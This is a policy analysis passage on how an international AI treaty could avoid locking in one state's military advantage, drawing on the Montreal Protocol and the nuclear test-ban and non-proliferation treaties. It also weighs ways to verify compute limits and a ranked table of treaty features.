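Poorer countries also got help. Those that used little of the chemicals had ten more years to give them up, and the countries that had used the most made the earliest cuts. In 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund that would pay poorer countries' extra costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for money and technology. Richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and a contested vote needs a majority of each group.

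An AI treaty could copy all of this, but it would face harder conditions. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals at a reasonable cost, and no country's military strength depended on them. Armies did use one group, the halons, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but the protocol let them keep using recycled stocks. Cheating was also easier to detect, because emissions of the banned chemicals can be measured in the air, while a secret training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

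### How the test-ban treaty got stuck

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it. Some negotiating governments insisted on this so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay out while others gave up testing.

By 2025, 178 countries had ratified the treaty, but they included only 35 of the 44 whose ratification was required. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The requirement was meant to bind every important state, but it also allowed any one of them to stop the treaty from taking effect.

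India also objected to the ban itself, because countries that had already carried out many tests could use the results in computer simulations and keep improving their weapons, while newcomers could not catch up. The ban set the same rule for every state but favoured those with the most testing experience, much as an equal cap on training would favour the state with the most chips.

The treaty has still done some good. Its roughly 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and no other country is known to have tested in the 25 years after 1998. But because the treaty isn't in force, inspectors can't demand to visit a suspicious site.

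An AI treaty could use a threshold based on computing power instead of naming 44 states, but the threshold could be abused. Suppose State A has 10 million chips, its allies have 1 million, and its rival State B has 1 million. If the treaty took effect once states with 90 percent of the world's chips had ratified it, A and its allies could start without B, write the detailed rules, and cut B off from chips. It would be better to name the two or three states the treaty can't work without, and let everyone else join when they are ready.

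### Closing the other routes

*Military coverage* prevents a state from using a military exemption to keep its largest AI projects. The treaty need not limit every weapon. It could ban very large training runs in military data centres and leave drones to other negotiations, roughly as the MIRI draft does.

A treaty that *limits the leader first* is less likely to freeze an unequal balance. The Baruch Plan failed partly because each side wanted the other to take the first risk, so the early steps should be small and reversible. State A could seal 1 million of its 10 million chips for six months while B's inspectors watched, and B could then open its largest data centre. If B refused, A could break the seals, having lost little. A later ceiling of 4 million chips for each side would immediately cut A's advantage from 10:1 to 4:1 and let B catch up if it could get more chips. But A might refuse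 to give up so much.

*Inspection on equal terms* would prevent any state from using inspections to collect intelligence that others don't get. The MIRI draft falls short of this because its technical body would have to pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered, and could demand copies of models during training. Another article bars members from accessing each other's models without permission, so the drafters would need to reconcile the two provisions. It would be simpler to give all members the same short report on whether a site complied.

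*Joint risk findings* make it harder to use a disputed danger as an excuse for restrictions or force. Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of scientists from many countries assess the evidence before members tighten the limits. American and Chinese laboratories could run the same safety tests on the same model, then publish both sets of results and any disagreement. A government could still ignore the findings, but it would have to explain why it disagreed with its own experts.

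*Shared benefits* reduce the power that comes from controlling access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering participating countries AI technology or computing resources. But if the leading country can withdraw these benefits at will, as Washington did with Fable 5, they only create another kind of dependence. Members could instead pay for data centres in poorer countries through a fund with balanced voting. They would have to choose what to share, since a model for reading X-rays is safer to share than the tools for making chips.

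*Voting rules* determine who controls licences and definitions. A rule like the one for the Montreal fund could require a majority of the states with large AI industries and a majority of the rest. This would prevent the two strongest states from governing everyone else, while protecting the states that have to give up the most from being outvoted by the others. Deadlock would be more common than under a simple majority.

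*Expiry dates* keep a temporary advantage from becoming permanent. The MIRI draft has none, and although a country could leave with a year's notice, it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack afterwards. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely, so those without nuclear weapons lost a regular chance to demand disarmament in exchange for renewal.

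As the deadline approaches, states could also start racing to be ready when the limits end. A treaty could reduce that danger by letting only the parts that favour particular states, such as bans on selling chips to outsiders, lapse unless members renew them. Safety tests and limits that bind everyone could continue.

### Checking compliance without copying secrets

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs: checking that a state used its declared computing power as it claimed, and checking that it has no significant undeclared computing power. They propose six layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

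A developer could let the inspecting state check a declared training run by sending the run's code and data to a small group of computers that both states had inspected and guarded. Those computers would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and report only whether the results matched, so the inspecting state would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model. Sensors at the original data centre would show roughly how much work the chips had done in total, so the developer could not declare one run and hide another.

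A low limit on the size of a run requires the leaders to give up more, but it is much harder to check. Suppose inspectors check 90 days of activity at a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, or 900,000 chip-days. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 29,000 chip-days. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for nearly 97 percent of the chip-days. If the limit were 10²⁶, the centre couldn't reach it in 90 days even with every chip. A cheat could also spread a run across several data centres, using a little unexplained time at each.

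A simpler check is to inspect how the chips are wired, which inspectors could do without reading any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to and from users, but not the mass of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together.

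Several imperfect ways of detecting treaty violations can be effective in combination. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 78 percent of the time. Adding three technical methods, each with the same independent chance, would raise that to 95 percent. These figures are invented, and the chances would not be fully independent in practice. For example, a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence can also tell its staff what to say in interviews.

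Hidden sites are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find hidden data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect agencies to struggle to find those with fewer than 100. Enforcing their own threshold of 16 H100s would therefore depend heavily on honest national police and on people willing to report their employers.

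Much of the technology was not ready when these researchers wrote. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers had made much more progress, including on computers that two rivals would both trust with their secrets and devices that could reliably interpret the traffic between chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that inspectors with good access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

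### More chips, leaked secrets and slow talks

Critics can fairly object that equal caps on training still favour the state with more chips, as in the example of States A and B. The MIRI draft could also make it hard for B to catch up, because the Council may limit chip production and must approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment. Either member could use its veto to stop another country from building a chip factory.

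A ceiling on each state's total chips would address most of this objection, and automatic approval of equipment for factories under inspection would address more of it. Even without these measures, B might reasonably sign to escape the danger of a race, as the follower does in Gan's model.

Inspectors might also leak or steal secrets. Trager and colleagues would leave most inspections to each country's own regulator, while the international body checked how well the regulator worked. This protects companies' secrets, but it would not satisfy military rivals, because a government that wants to cheat can tell its regulator to ignore violations. Rivals would need their own inspectors on site, with firm limits on what those inspectors could take away. The MIRI draft, for instance, forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility. Some knowledge would probably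 leak anyway, but a leading state may accept that if it fears a rival's secret project more than being copied.

Broad negotiations may also move too slowly for a technology that changes every few months. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises this concern about international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments agree on the structure of the new organisation within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately. They would also let a small group start while wider talks continue.

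If a treaty starts with only a few countries, they can more easily write rules that suit themselves. Countries that join later should therefore get the same votes as the founders and an early review of the rules. In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This is a sensible compromise, provided the approving body includes more than two countries.

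### Which features matter most?

The table ranks the features by how much they would probably reduce the risk that a safety treaty locks in a military lead. Both ratings are judgements based on the proposals and how governments have behaved.

| Feature | Route to advantage it closes | Risk removed | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coverage | Moving forbidden work to exempt sites | Large | Low |
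| Inspection on equal terms | One-sided intelligence and secret violations | Large | Low, but better for civilian sites |
| Limits on the leader first | Freezing unequal stocks | Large | Low, except for small reversible steps |
| Independent findings before force | Using a violation to excuse an attack | Large | Low |
| Balanced voting | Control of licences and definitions | Medium | Medium |
| Shared benefits | Control of access | Medium | Medium |
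| Universal participation | Excluding rivals, and havens for developers | Medium | High if a small group can start, low if everyone must ratify |
| Expiry dates | Making a temporary advantage permanent | Medium | Medium |
| Joint risk findings | Exaggerating or inventing a danger | Small to medium | High |

The treaty features that would help most tend to be the hardest to get, because they require the strongest states to give something up. Governments could begin with joint tests, open membership and renewal dates, which require little sacrifice, but these would not show that a leading state was willing to limit itself. A small step by that state, such as sealing some chips under foreign inspection, would be better evidence of its willingness and could come early, since the state could reverse it.

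Some treaty features are much less useful alone. Covering military sites does little if nobody can inspect them, and equal inspection of civilian sites might push secret work into military ones. If negotiators can't yet get both military coverage and equal inspection, they could set a date for adding military data centres and let the restrictions on other countries lapse if the leading states miss it.
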